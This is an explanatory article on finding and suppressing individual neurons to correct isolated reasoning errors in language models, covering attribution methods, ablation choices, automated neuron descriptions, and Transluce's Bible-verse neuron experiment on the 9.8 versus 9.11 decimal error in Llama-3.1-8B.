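# Neuron-level fixes for isolated reasoning errors in language models

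## What is a neuron-level fix, and what would count as success?

A neuron-level fix is a change to a few of a language model's internal units, called neurons, that corrects one particular mistake. The standard example is that several language models, asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, have answered 9.11. One of them is Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Its answer changes when researchers set some of its neurons to zero while it runs, without retraining it or rewording the question. In the best-known version of the experiment, those neurons are associated with Bible verses.

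### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that handles text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word, or a short run of digits or punctuation. The number 9.11 often becomes three tokens, "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9", according to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then converts the final vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely it is to come next. The model got the decimal question wrong because "11" scored higher than "8" at the point where the two possible answers diverge.

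The model gets from the first vector to the last mostly by addition. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token position as having a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's own vector. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. The stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing itself.

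Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, also called a feedforward network). The heads move information between positions by taking input from one token's residual stream and adding their output to another's, so information about both 9.8 and 9.11 can reach the position where the answer begins. The MLP works on each position separately.

Neurons are the hidden units of the MLPs. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses the word only for the outputs of the MLP's non-linear function, and calls individual values anywhere else in the network "units" or "dimensions". Other papers use "neuron" more loosely, which matters when comparing their results. An MLP typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so a model with dozens of layers has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more.

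The arithmetic of a single neuron is short. In the notation of a standard MLP, which Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, set out, the neuron's activation at a given token is

a = σ(w · x)

where x is the residual stream at that token after normalisation, w is a vector of weights that training has fixed, and σ is a simple curve that lets large positive inputs through and squashes negative ones toward zero. The activation then scales a second fixed vector, the neuron's output vector v, and the MLP adds the total over all its neurons, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, to the residual stream. (Llama's MLPs have an extra multiplication in the formula for a. The output step is the same.)

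A neuron therefore always changes the residual stream along the same line, and only the size and sign of the change vary from token to token. Setting a to zero removes the term av from the sum and leaves every other term in that layer unchanged. Later layers then receive a slightly different vector, so their heads and neurons may respond differently. The final scores are thus affected both directly, by the missing term, and indirectly, by any changes in how later layers respond.

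Researchers call this operation suppression or ablation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that setting a neuron's activation to zero is simpler than replacing it with its average over a dataset, but may produce activations unlike those the model normally has. They use the average in their main experiments.

### Features and polysemantic neurons

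Many neurons have several roles, so suppressing one to fix an error can also affect other behavior. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One neuron in a small language model, for example, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by spreading them over overlapping sets of neurons, provided that each concept comes up only rarely.

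Suppression is therefore risky, because removing a neuron for its part in one mistake also removes whatever it contributes elsewhere. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) illustrates this on a small scale with words that have two meanings. In GPT-2, an old and small model, suppressing neurons that respond selectively to one meaning of a word raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.55 on sentences using that meaning. Perplexity hardly changed on sentences using the other meaning, falling by 0.10. Suppressing neurons that respond to the word under either meaning was not selective in this way. For the word "match", doing so in one layer harmed both meanings equally. The individual effects were small, but no choice of threshold or strength would have limited the harm to one meaning.

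Features are an attempt at a better unit than neurons. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, a weighted combination of many neurons, that represents a single concept. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network with a very wide hidden layer, which they train to reconstruct the model's activations from a few active features out of many. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* used an SAE to break a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Switching off a feature means subtracting its contribution from the activations, which may change many neurons slightly rather than one neuron completely, as neuron suppression does.

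SAEs reduce the overlap between concepts but don't eliminate it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found less overlap in larger SAEs than in smaller ones, but some polysemantic features remained. The rebuilt activations also lose information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 ran on activations rebuilt from 16 million features, and its predictions dropped to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Anyone editing a model through an SAE has to separate the effect of this loss from the effect of the edit. Editing neurons directly avoids the loss because they are already part of the model, and Arora and colleagues argue that neurons work as well as SAE features for tracing a computation.

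### Isolated errors and missing abilities

An isolated error is a narrow, repeatable mistake by a model that handles closely similar questions correctly. Its success on those similar questions matters because suppressing neurons cannot add a procedure for comparing decimals to a network that never learned one. At most, suppression can uncover a procedure that is already there but that something else overrides.

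The decimal error in Llama looks like a case of this. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version of the model trained to follow instructions, on the same question in two formats. The model answered incorrectly every time when the question was in its official chat format, and correctly every time when the question followed a plain "Q:". The network therefore already has what it needs to answer this question correctly.

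How much of this ability the model has is less clear from that one question, because a model that always favoured the number with fewer digits would also pick 9.8 without comparing the values. Correct answers over many pairs in the plain format would be better evidence of a real ability, if they included pairs such as 9.8 and 9.85, where the longer number is larger.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* describes a broad weakness. In tests from 2024, adding irrelevant numbers to mathematics problems cut the performance of some models by as much as 65%. This failure occurred across many different problems, so it is a poor candidate for a repair confined to a few neurons. The difference between isolated and broad errors is a matter of degree, and classifying an error requires testing a good range of similar questions.

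In an ordinary program, the decimal mistake would be a bug in a particular line of code. That line might treat the digits after the point as whole numbers, so that 11 counts as larger than 8. A programmer could read the line, see why it is wrong, correct it, and work out from the rest of the code which other results would change.

A trained network has no line of code that states the rule it follows. Sharkey and colleagues stress that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Training can produce mechanisms no programmer would have chosen. For example, a small transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Elhage and colleagues compare their work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. If anything,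 the comparison understates the difficulty, because a person originally wrote the compiled program's source code.

When researchers suppress some neurons and the model then gives the right answer, they have found a place where intervening works. They still need further experiments to learn what rule produced the wrong answer and what else the intervention will change.

### Five tests of a repair

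An apparent repair can mislead in several ways, and the following tests catch most of them.

1. The repair corrects the error. The model's actual answer has to change, and it has to stay changed when someone rewords the question or swaps the order of the numbers. Researchers often measure something softer, the difference between the scores of the right token and the wrong one. That difference is a useful gauge of progress, but it can shrink a long way while the wrong token stays in front.

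2. The repair works on held-out examples, meaning examples that nobody used to find or tune it. Arora and colleagues, for instance, chose neurons involved in subject–verb agreement using 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated their choice on 40 others. With decimals, the make-up of the held-out set matters as much as its size. In 9.8 versus 9.11 the shorter number is the larger, so an intervention that merely tilts the model toward shorter numbers will pass on any set of pairs built the same way. A few pairs like 9.8 and 9.85 would expose it.

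3. The repair beats suppression of comparable units. Questions with two possible answers make this test indispensable, because if a model is always wrong, any disturbance big enough to make it guess will lift its accuracy from zero to about 50%. *Truth Neurons* (2025) used the simplest control: after suppressing neurons linked to truthful answers, the experimenters suppressed an equal number of neurons picked at random. This is a fairly lenient comparison. Neurons from the top of a ranking tend to matter a good deal, and it does not take many of them. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began to fall somewhere between 10 and 100 suppressed neurons when the experimenters took them in order of rank for the task, while Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model of similar size, dropped sharply between 100 and 1,000. A random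 handful would rarely be that influential. A stricter control would suppress neurons in the same layers, with similar activations on the same questions, that have no known link to the proposed cause.

4. The repair spares other abilities. The choice of checks decides what damage becomes visible, as an experiment by Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, illustrates. They zeroed 30% of the components of one hidden vector in Llama-3.2-3B, selecting the components most active for a given news topic. (They call these components neurons, though they are not MLP neurons, and the intervention is far blunter than any neuron-level fix.) Accuracy on the chosen topic fell by 93 percentage points, as intended, and accuracy on the other topics fell by 66. Perplexity on Wikipedia text went from 7.0 to 12.8. Yet the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, slipped only from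 0.53 to 0.51. Anyone who had checked MMLU alone would have thought the edit nearly harmless. The checks that matter most lie close to the repaired error, and for decimals those include software version numbers, where 9.11 really does come after 9.8.

5. A cause explains the repair, and that cause predicts new results. For Sharkey and colleagues, validating an explanation means asking whether it makes good predictions about the network's behaviour, and they complain that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions. The label on a neuron is a hypothesis of this kind. Researchers commonly get it by looking at the texts on which the neuron is most active, and the choice of texts can decide the label: the same review cites work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model, in which people gave dramatically different meanings to the same directions depending on the dataset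 they saw. Tokenisation makes a good trial case for this test. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* attributes the decimal error to it, on the grounds that the model compares the final tokens and 11 is more than 9. Taken alone, that account predicts the error wherever those tokens appear. But the plain-format question in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* contains the same two numbers as the chat-format one and gets the right answer every time. Tokenisation may still contribute, but something in the surrounding format must decide whether the error surfaces.

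## How are the neurons behind an error found and switched off?

The usual procedure starts from one wrong answer. A researcher picks the output token that expresses the mistake, scores every neuron by how far it pushed the model toward that token, and reruns the model with the high-scoring neurons suppressed as a group. As a control, the researcher also runs the model with a comparable group of other neurons suppressed. Scoring is the hard part because the exact method is to rerun the model without each neuron in turn, and a model has too many neurons for that.

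### What to measure

Neurons should be scored at the first token where the right and wrong answers differ, which is "11" if the model answers 9.11 instead of 9.8. If the model writes out its reasoning, the mistake may already appear in an earlier sentence, such as one stating that 11 is greater than 8. Scoring neurons at the final answer would then mostly find neurons that copy the conclusion from the earlier text.

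The researcher then needs a number that tracks the mistake. This can be z, the log-probability of the wrong token, or the wrong token's lead, which is its logit (its score before conversion to a probability) minus the right token's logit. The two measures can pick out different neurons. A neuron that raises the logits of "11" and "8" equally makes both more probable and all other tokens less probable, so it raises z, but suppressing it does not change the lead. The lead is therefore the better guide to a repair when there is one obvious right answer, as with decimals. Arora and colleagues use it for pairs of verbs such as "is" and "are". For questions without such a pair, they add up the logits of the five most likely tokens, which finds neurons that matter to the answer but does not distinguish those that push it the wrong way.

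### Scoring the neurons

The crudest way to score a neuron is by its activation. This rules out neurons at zero, which contribute nothing, but a strongly active neuron may not affect the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example with features rather than neurons. The question "What is the color of grass?" activated two features that both responded to the word "green" and favoured green-related tokens. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other changed nothing, because that feature fed later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

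A better score takes the output into account. The gradient ∂z/∂e is the rate at which z changes when the neuron's activation e (the a of the earlier formula) changes slightly. Multiplying the two gives

score = e · ∂z/∂e

which estimates how much z would fall if the activation went from e to zero. With an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3, the score is 0.6. A positive score marks a neuron that favours the mistake and a negative score one that opposes it. Activations in Llama can themselves be negative, so the sign of the activation doesn't settle the matter. One forward run of the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give the scores of all neurons at all tokens at once.

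If the model gets some version of the question right, the researcher can also compare the failing run with the working one and look for neurons whose activations differ. On its own this comparison has two blind spots. Changing the format of a question changes many neurons that respond to formatting and have no bearing on the numbers, and a neuron that favours "11" equally in both runs won't show up at all. Multiplying the difference by the gradient deals with the irrelevant neurons:

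score = (e′ − e) · ∂m/∂e

Here m is the lead, e is the activation in the failing run and e′ is the activation in the working run. This method, called attribution patching, estimates how the lead would change if the neuron took its value from the working run, so a neuron that favours the mistake now has a negative score. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) points out that the two prompts need to match token for token at nearly every position. They do if 9.11 is replaced with another number of the same length. A prompt in Llama's chat format and one in the plain "Q:" format don't match, because the chat format adds tokens.

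Activation patching measures directly what these scores estimate. The researcher records a neuron's activation on the working prompt, copies it into a run of the failing prompt, and checks how the lead changes. Each neuron at each token needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron-token pairs for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, so even a 20-token question would take about nine million runs. Kramár and colleagues therefore rank neurons by attribution patching, then patch them one by one from the top of the list. This identifies neurons that scored high by mistake, but it misses any important neuron that the ranking put near the bottom.

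Kramár and colleagues found two ways a gradient estimate can understate a unit's importance. The first is saturation. If a unit feeds an attention head that already puts nearly all its weight on one token, the gradient is close to zero because a slight change in the unit has almost no effect, but a large change might redirect the head to another token. The second is cancellation between a unit's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the true total is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

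Integrated gradients is an older method that reduces the first problem. It measures the gradient at several points between a baseline value and the actual activation and averages them:

score = (e − e₀) · average of ∂m/∂e between e₀ and e

The baseline e₀ can be zero or the activation from the working run. If the slope is flat near e but steep further along, the average includes the steep part. When only one neuron is changed, the score converges on that neuron's true effect as the number of points grows. Each point requires a backward pass, and Arora and colleagues used ten points.

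*RelP* (relevance patching; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) needs only one backward pass. It keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient computed by simpler rules. The forward pass is unchanged. In the backward pass, RelP treats several input-dependent quantities as constants: the attention weights, the number by which each normalisation step divides, and the part of a neuron's activation function that scales its input. The remaining computation is linear, so contributions add up properly from layer to layer. Llama's MLPs also multiply two input-dependent values, and an ordinary gradient credits the whole product to each. RelP gives each value half the credit so that the product counts once.

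RelP can be much more accurate than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences like "Then, Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a ring to", where the model has to supply "Anna". For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, which is no better than chance, and RelP had 0.956. They tested the summed outputs of MLPs rather than single neurons, but Arora and colleagues found RelP better than integrated gradients on single neurons too. Because RelP holds attention fixed, it underestimates the effect of a neuron that causes an error by changing where a later head attends.

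### From scores to a repair: a worked example

In an invented example, the wrong answer leads the right one by 1.2 logits, and neurons A, B and C contribute 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 to that lead. Together they contribute 1.5, so the rest of the model contributes 0.3 towards the right answer.

| Neurons suppressed | Lead of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| A | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 |
| C | 0.8 |
| A and B | 0.1 |
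| A and C | 0.2 |
| B and C | 0.3 |
| A, B and C | −0.3 |

The answer reverses only when researchers suppress all three neurons. Someone who suppressed them one at a time and checked only the model's answer would conclude that none was responsible, so researchers measure the lead and suppress neurons in groups.

The reversal also doesn't fully remove the error. A lead of 1.2 logits makes the wrong token about 3.3 times as likely as the right one, and a lead of −0.3 makes it about 0.74 times as likely. If these were the only two possible tokens, the wrong token's probability would fall from 77% to 43%. A model that always outputs the most likely token would now answer correctly every time, but one that samples from its probabilities would still be wrong about 43% of the time.

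The table assumes that contributions simply add up. Suppose that a later neuron, D, is inactive while any of the first three is active, but adds 0.4 to the wrong answer's lead once all three are off. Suppressing all three then leaves the wrong answer ahead by −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1, so the error remains. This could not be predicted from any of the scores, and it shows up only in a run with all three suppressed. The gradient through D is zero in the normal run because D is on the flat part of its curve. Integrated gradients and even activation patching would still give 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 if applied to A, B and C separately, because removing any one of them leaves D inactive.

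Later neurons that react in strict proportion to a change in an earlier one distort the estimate less, because the gradient runs through the later layers and already includes their reactions. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found such neurons in four models. Their opposition to an earlier neuron shrank almost linearly as that neuron's signal weakened. The relationship stayed linear only within the range of activations that the prompts naturally produced.

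How much do the disproportionate reactions matter in practice? Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined where the straight-line estimate goes wrong. If the activation changes by δ, the largest part of what the estimate leaves out is

½ · δ² · ∂²m/∂e²

The second derivative measures how quickly the slope changes. It comes mostly from how the rest of the network responds, not from the bend in the neuron's own curve, and that response is the main source of error in the estimate. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimate with the local curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than leaving it uncorrected.

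They can calculate the missing term with one extra backward pass and judge how far to trust the original estimate from the ratio of the term to the estimate. If the ratio is near zero, the estimate is probably sound, but if it is near one, the error may be as large as the estimate. So they score everything with little compute, flag the doubtful cases and correct only those. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that splits the change into five steps cut the error by up to 82%. But the flag applies to one component at a time, and a group adds an extra term for every pair of members, so a low-risk flag on A, B and C would not have revealed D.

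Choosing which neurons to switch off involves judgement. The simplest method is to take the few with the highest scores, and another is to group neurons with related descriptions. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 high-scoring neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them by hand into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor, where zero suppresses the group and a negative factor reverses its contribution. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group, whose label was just as sensible, didn't alter the top answer.

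A researcher can also choose which tokens to intervene on and how strongly, and with so many options, some combination may fix a single question by luck. Comparisons with similar groups of other neurons help rule this out only if the researcher searches those groups just as thoroughly. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory forum post on neurons in the small model Gemma-2-2B, reports effects that passed sign and position checks as well as a comparison with random neurons. The sign and position checks suit repairs too. Amplifying the chosen neurons should make the error worse, and suppressing them at an irrelevant token should leave the error unchanged.

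### What value to put in place of the old one

Zero can be an unusual value for a neuron, and setting a neuron to zero may send later layers a misleading signal. Suppose a neuron is at 3 when a statement is true and at 1 when it is false. A researcher who sets it to zero to remove this information instead gives later layers a stronger "false" signal than a false statement normally would, whether the statement is true or false. The neutral value is 2, halfway between 1 and 3.

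Ahmad and colleagues place every ablation on a scale of this kind, where +1 is the neuron's normal value, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is its value on the opposite statement. In the example, zeroing the neuron puts it at −2 for the true statement and +2 for the false one. The same method of "switching off" may therefore affect two neurons, or one neuron on two prompts, very differently.

Besides the average over a dataset (mean ablation), the main alternatives to zero are these:

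- Resample ablation uses the neuron's value on some other input, drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation uses its value on a matched prompt that lacks the relevant information.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that changes the model's outputs least, which Li and Janson find by gradient descent.

Li and Janson separate two kinds of harm that an ablation can do. Deletion is the loss of the information about the input that the component passed to later layers. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts it in a state that never occurred in training. Replacing the component's output with any constant deletes all the information, so optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least harm, also has the least spoofing. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, optimal ablation did only 11% as much harm as zero ablation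 for the median component, and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the harm from zero ablation therefore came from the inserted value. These components were attention heads and entire MLP layers, and the gap should be smaller for a neuron that is already close to zero on most text.

Optimal ablation uses the constant that best preserves the model's existing outputs. If a researcher computed it on the failing questions, it would preserve the wrong answers as far as possible. For repair, it makes more sense to compute the constant on ordinary text, where the existing behaviour is worth keeping. A researcher could instead search for the constant that gives the most correct answers on decimals, but this is a small amount of training, so any gain would need to be tested on held-out questions.

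### Suppression, weight edits and retraining

All of these interventions happen while the model runs. A few lines of code replace an activation without changing the weights, so deleting the code restores the original model. The researcher can also limit the suppression to certain tokens or prompts.

Editing the weights is an easy way to switch a neuron off permanently. Replacing its output vector v with zeros has the same effect as setting its activation to zero at every token of every input. Making mean ablation permanent also requires adding a constant vector, the average activation times v, to the layer's output. The edited model needs no special code and can run wherever the original could, but the neuron is now off in every conversation, including those where it was useful.

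If suppressing neurons suggests that a model confuses decimals with chapter-and-verse references, developers might use that finding to guide retraining, adding more examples that contain both. Retraining can adjust any weight in the network, and it may teach the model to tell the two apart rather than remove the neurons' influence everywhere. It may also correct the answers in some other way and leave the suspect neurons unchanged, so developers would have to score the neurons again to find out whether the improvement had anything to do with the suspected confusion.

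### Where neuron descriptions come from

The labels that describe what each neuron means come from a separate procedure, not from any of the scores. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* applied this procedure to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, with GPT-4 writing the explanations. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) did the same for every neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. Their research lab, Transluce, uses these descriptions in Monitor, its interface for inspecting models. Steinhardt's *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* describes how the lab used Monitor to investigate why models often call 9.8 smaller than 9.11.

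Choi and colleagues first ran a large collection of web text and chats through Llama and kept the excerpts on which each neuron was most active, treating positive and negative activations separately. They gave a language model 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the most active tokens highlighted, to generate a description of the neuron, and repeated this 25 times. A second model, the simulator, used each description to predict the neuron's activation on further excerpts. The researchers kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the real activations.

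Candidate descriptions of the same neuron can score very differently. For one neuron in the last layer, "mentions of stability, reliability" scored 0.08, while a list of word fragments containing "ab", such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86. Over 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and a human expert's averaged 0.55. The simulator had been trained on automatic descriptions, which may have raised their scores, but they also scored higher with a simulator that hadn't been, by 0.38 to 0.34.

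A description with a high score may still miss some of what a neuron does. The test excerpts were mostly ones on which the neuron was extremely active, and Choi and colleagues note that neurons with high attribution for a given behaviour may be active at more moderate levels, which the descriptions might not cover. A single description also fits a polysemantic neuron poorly, and *NeuronScope* (2026) criticises the use of single descriptions for producing vague generalisations.

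The more serious limitation for repairs is that these descriptions cover what makes a neuron fire but not what it then does. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that is active on text about bidding and business competition. It promotes the word "war", which makes sense given phrases like "bidding war" and "trade war". Judged by its inputs alone, it looks like a feature for commercial offers, and suppressing it for that reason would interfere with the word "war", which the input description doesn't mention.

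Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether Transluce's descriptions of 2,560 Llama neurons correctly predict what activates each neuron and how it affects the model's output. To test activation, they had a language model write sentences that should activate the neuron according to its description, and others that should not. The first set produced the higher activation for 89.8% of neurons. To test the effect on output, they forced the neuron to extreme values while Llama wrote text, did the same with two random neurons, and had a judge model choose which text matched the description. It chose correctly 39% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Part of this poor result must come from the test, because one neuron often has little visible effect on a text. Descriptions based on the tokens that a neuron's output vector promotes did better, but only reached 45.8%.

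The tokens promoted by the output vector are also only part of the effect, as the two "green" features showed. Anthropic's researchers turned that example into a small test with ten groups of similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. A perfect ranking scored 0, and a random order averaged 0.5. Given only the texts that most activated each feature, Claude averaged 0.457. Adding the promoted tokens lowered this to 0.446, and adding the later features that each one feeds lowered it to 0.355.

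While using Monitor, Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons in Llama that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. They say superposition may be responsible. If so, the label could be accurate for a neuron's strongest activations but still wrongly explain what the neuron was doing in the text at hand.

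## What happened when Bible-verse neurons were switched off in Llama?

Llama's "bible" neurons were central to the best-known repair of the decimal error. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported the repair in *Monitor: An AI-Driven Observability Interface*, which was among the first work from Transluce. The lab opened in October 2024, and its launch letter describes it as an independent non-profit that wants to use AI to explain other AI systems.

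Meng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 was bigger, and it chose 9.11. They found active neurons whose descriptions mentioned the September 11 attacks, gravity and Bible verses. When they suppressed several hundred neurons chosen by their descriptions, the model chose 9.8. On 1,280 similar questions, suppressing Bible-verse neurons raised accuracy from 55% to 76%. The result applies only to this model, which was small even for 2024.

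### How Monitor finds themes among active neurons

Monitor shows which neurons are active while Llama handles a conversation, with a short description of each. It looks up the descriptions in a database that Choi and colleagues had already built for all 458,752 neurons. The database cost about $21,000 to produce, or less than five cents per neuron.

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) used the code that Transluce (2024) released for Monitor to work out which neurons appear in the list. On at least one token in the conversation, the neuron's activation must be so high or so low that only about one token in 100,000 would produce a value that extreme. An automatic filter must also have marked the neuron's description as interesting.

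The resulting list is too long to read, so Monitor includes what Transluce calls an AI linter. In programming, a linter is a tool that scans code for likely mistakes. Monitor's linter looks for themes among the active neurons, in four steps that Dasdan and colleagues describe:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, shortens each neuron's description.
2. An embedding model converts each shortened description into a vector, giving similar vectors to descriptions with similar meanings.
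3. A clustering algorithm keeps merging the most similar groups of descriptions until the average distance between the groups that remain is above a set limit.
4. GPT-4o-mini reads the descriptions in each cluster, writes a title for it, and rates how closely they are related on a scale from 1 to 7.

Two neurons with similar descriptions end up in the same cluster even if they have opposite effects on the answer, because the clusters depend on the wording of the descriptions. Nobody checks the cluster titles against the neurons' activations, so a title only summarizes descriptions that are partly reliable. Choi and colleagues say that the linter sometimes fails to show informative clusters.

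Dasdan and colleagues ran 54 moral questions through Monitor, allowing answers of up to 600 tokens, and got between 286 and 755 clusters per question. Some prominent cluster titles matched the question's setting, such as the machinery in a version of the trolley problem. The researchers warn that a neuron's high rank in Monitor's list does not show that it influenced the answer.

Another problem is that Monitor fills in its default list after Llama has finished replying, and includes activity on the reply's tokens. Some of the listed neurons may therefore be responding to an answer the model has already given.

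### From one wrong answer to 500 neurons

For the decimal question, the linter found clusters about September 11 and gravity. The number 9.11 resembles 9/11, and 9.8 is the acceleration due to gravity at the Earth's surface in metres per second squared. Neurons that respond to these associations would probably be active on the two numbers even if the neurons didn't contribute to the mistake.

Meng and colleagues then used attribution, which ranks neurons by their estimated influence on a chosen output instead of by their activity. This added a cluster about Bible verses, which suggested a possible explanation. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after 9:8, just as September 11 comes after September 8. A model that treated the numbers as verses or dates, and "later" as "bigger", would choose 9.11. Gravity doesn't fit this explanation, because 9.8 metres per second squared is an ordinary decimal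 and gives no reason to rank 9.11 above it.

To test the idea, the researchers suppressed the 500 neurons whose descriptions best matched the phrase "bible verses", and then those that best matched "terrorist attacks". Llama now answered correctly.

Five hundred neurons are about 0.11% of the total, but 500 is a round number, not an estimate of how many neurons cause the error. The researchers chose the neurons by their descriptions, so the set may include many that were inactive on the question and some that made the right answer more likely. It may also leave out neurons that contributed to the mistake but were described as being about something else. A much smaller set could be enough to correct the answer.

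Suppressing a neuron because of its description can also remove a response that the description doesn't mention, since some of Llama's neurons have one meaning when their activation is positive and another when it is negative. One neuron has strongly positive activations on text about the east coast of the United States and strongly negative ones on text about the Pacific Northwest. Suppressing it for its "east coast" description would remove both responses.

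One corrected answer is weak evidence, because Monitor makes it easy to try one theme after another until something works. A reader who commented on Transluce's launch letter described a similar success with spelling, after Llama had said that there were no r's in "berry". Monitor showed clusters of neurons about currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly counted two. The explanation is appealing, but the reader gave no results for other words. Llama might now answer "two" for every word, including "mirror", which has three.

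### The test on 1,280 questions

Meng and colleagues combined 20 whole numbers with four one-digit and four two-digit decimal endings, which gave 20 × 4 × 4 = 320 pairs of numbers like 9.8 and 9.11. They put each pair into two question templates in both orders, for a total of 1,280 questions.

| Neurons suppressed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54–57% |
| Bible verses | 76% |
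| Bible verses, dates and phone versions | 79% in the figure, 77% in the text |

The write-up gives two different values for the last result, but the conclusion is about the same with either. Phone versions belong in the same group as Bible verses and dates because 9.11 also comes after 9.8 in software numbering.

The unmodified model was wrong on 45% of the questions, or about 576 of them. With the Bible-verse neurons suppressed it was wrong on 24%, or about 307. The number of errors thus fell by about 269, which is 47% of the original total:

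(45 − 24) / 45 ≈ 0.47

The gain of 269 correct answers is a net figure. Suppression might have corrected 269 wrong answers and changed nothing else, or corrected 400 and made 131 right answers wrong. The overall percentages don't show which happened, though the two cases have very different implications for anyone who wants to use the repair.

The 55% baseline is higher than the original question would suggest, since *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* found that this model almost always gets that question wrong in its chat format. But the model doesn't fail on every pair, and in that paper's tests it correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12. The 1,280 questions therefore include both ones the model already answered correctly and ones it got wrong.

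This mixture makes the result more convincing in one respect, because guessing cannot explain it. If suppressing the Bible-verse neurons had simply made the model answer at random, accuracy would have fallen from 55% to 50%. The suppression must have pushed the answers in a particular direction.

Chance is not a good explanation either. Switching off the Bible-verse neurons added about 269 correct answers, while switching off random neurons changed the total by between 13 fewer and 26 more. The questions overlap heavily, since each pair appears four times and all the pairs share a few endings, so they provide less evidence than 1,280 unrelated questions would. But the difference would remain large even after a generous allowance for this overlap.

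Also switching off the date and phone-version neurons brought only another 13 or 38 correct answers, depending on which of the two reported values is right. The three groups may share many neurons, or dates and versions may have little to do with the mistake once the Bible-verse neurons are off. Deciding between these explanations would require suppressing each group separately and counting the neurons they share.

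Even with all three groups suppressed, the model got more than a fifth of the decimal comparisons wrong, so the repair is only partial and the model still can't be trusted with decimals.

### The authors' doubts about the explanation

Meng and colleagues say, among other doubts, that they may have overfitted, meaning that their choices may suit these questions better than others. The risk is limited because they did not train anything on the 1,280 questions and chose neurons by matching descriptions to a phrase. But a researcher who tries several phrases and reports the most successful one is still fitting the data. The variation seen with random neurons is too small to explain 76%, but results may vary much more between themes than between random groups, so it matters how many themes the researchers tried. A test on held-out questions would show how much of the improvement carries over to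 new ones.

The researchers also note that the neurons may be polysemantic. For example, a "bible" neuron might respond to any two numbers separated by punctuation, and have been given that label because such pairs are common in Bible quotations. Suppressing it could then correct the answer even though the model never confused decimals with verses.

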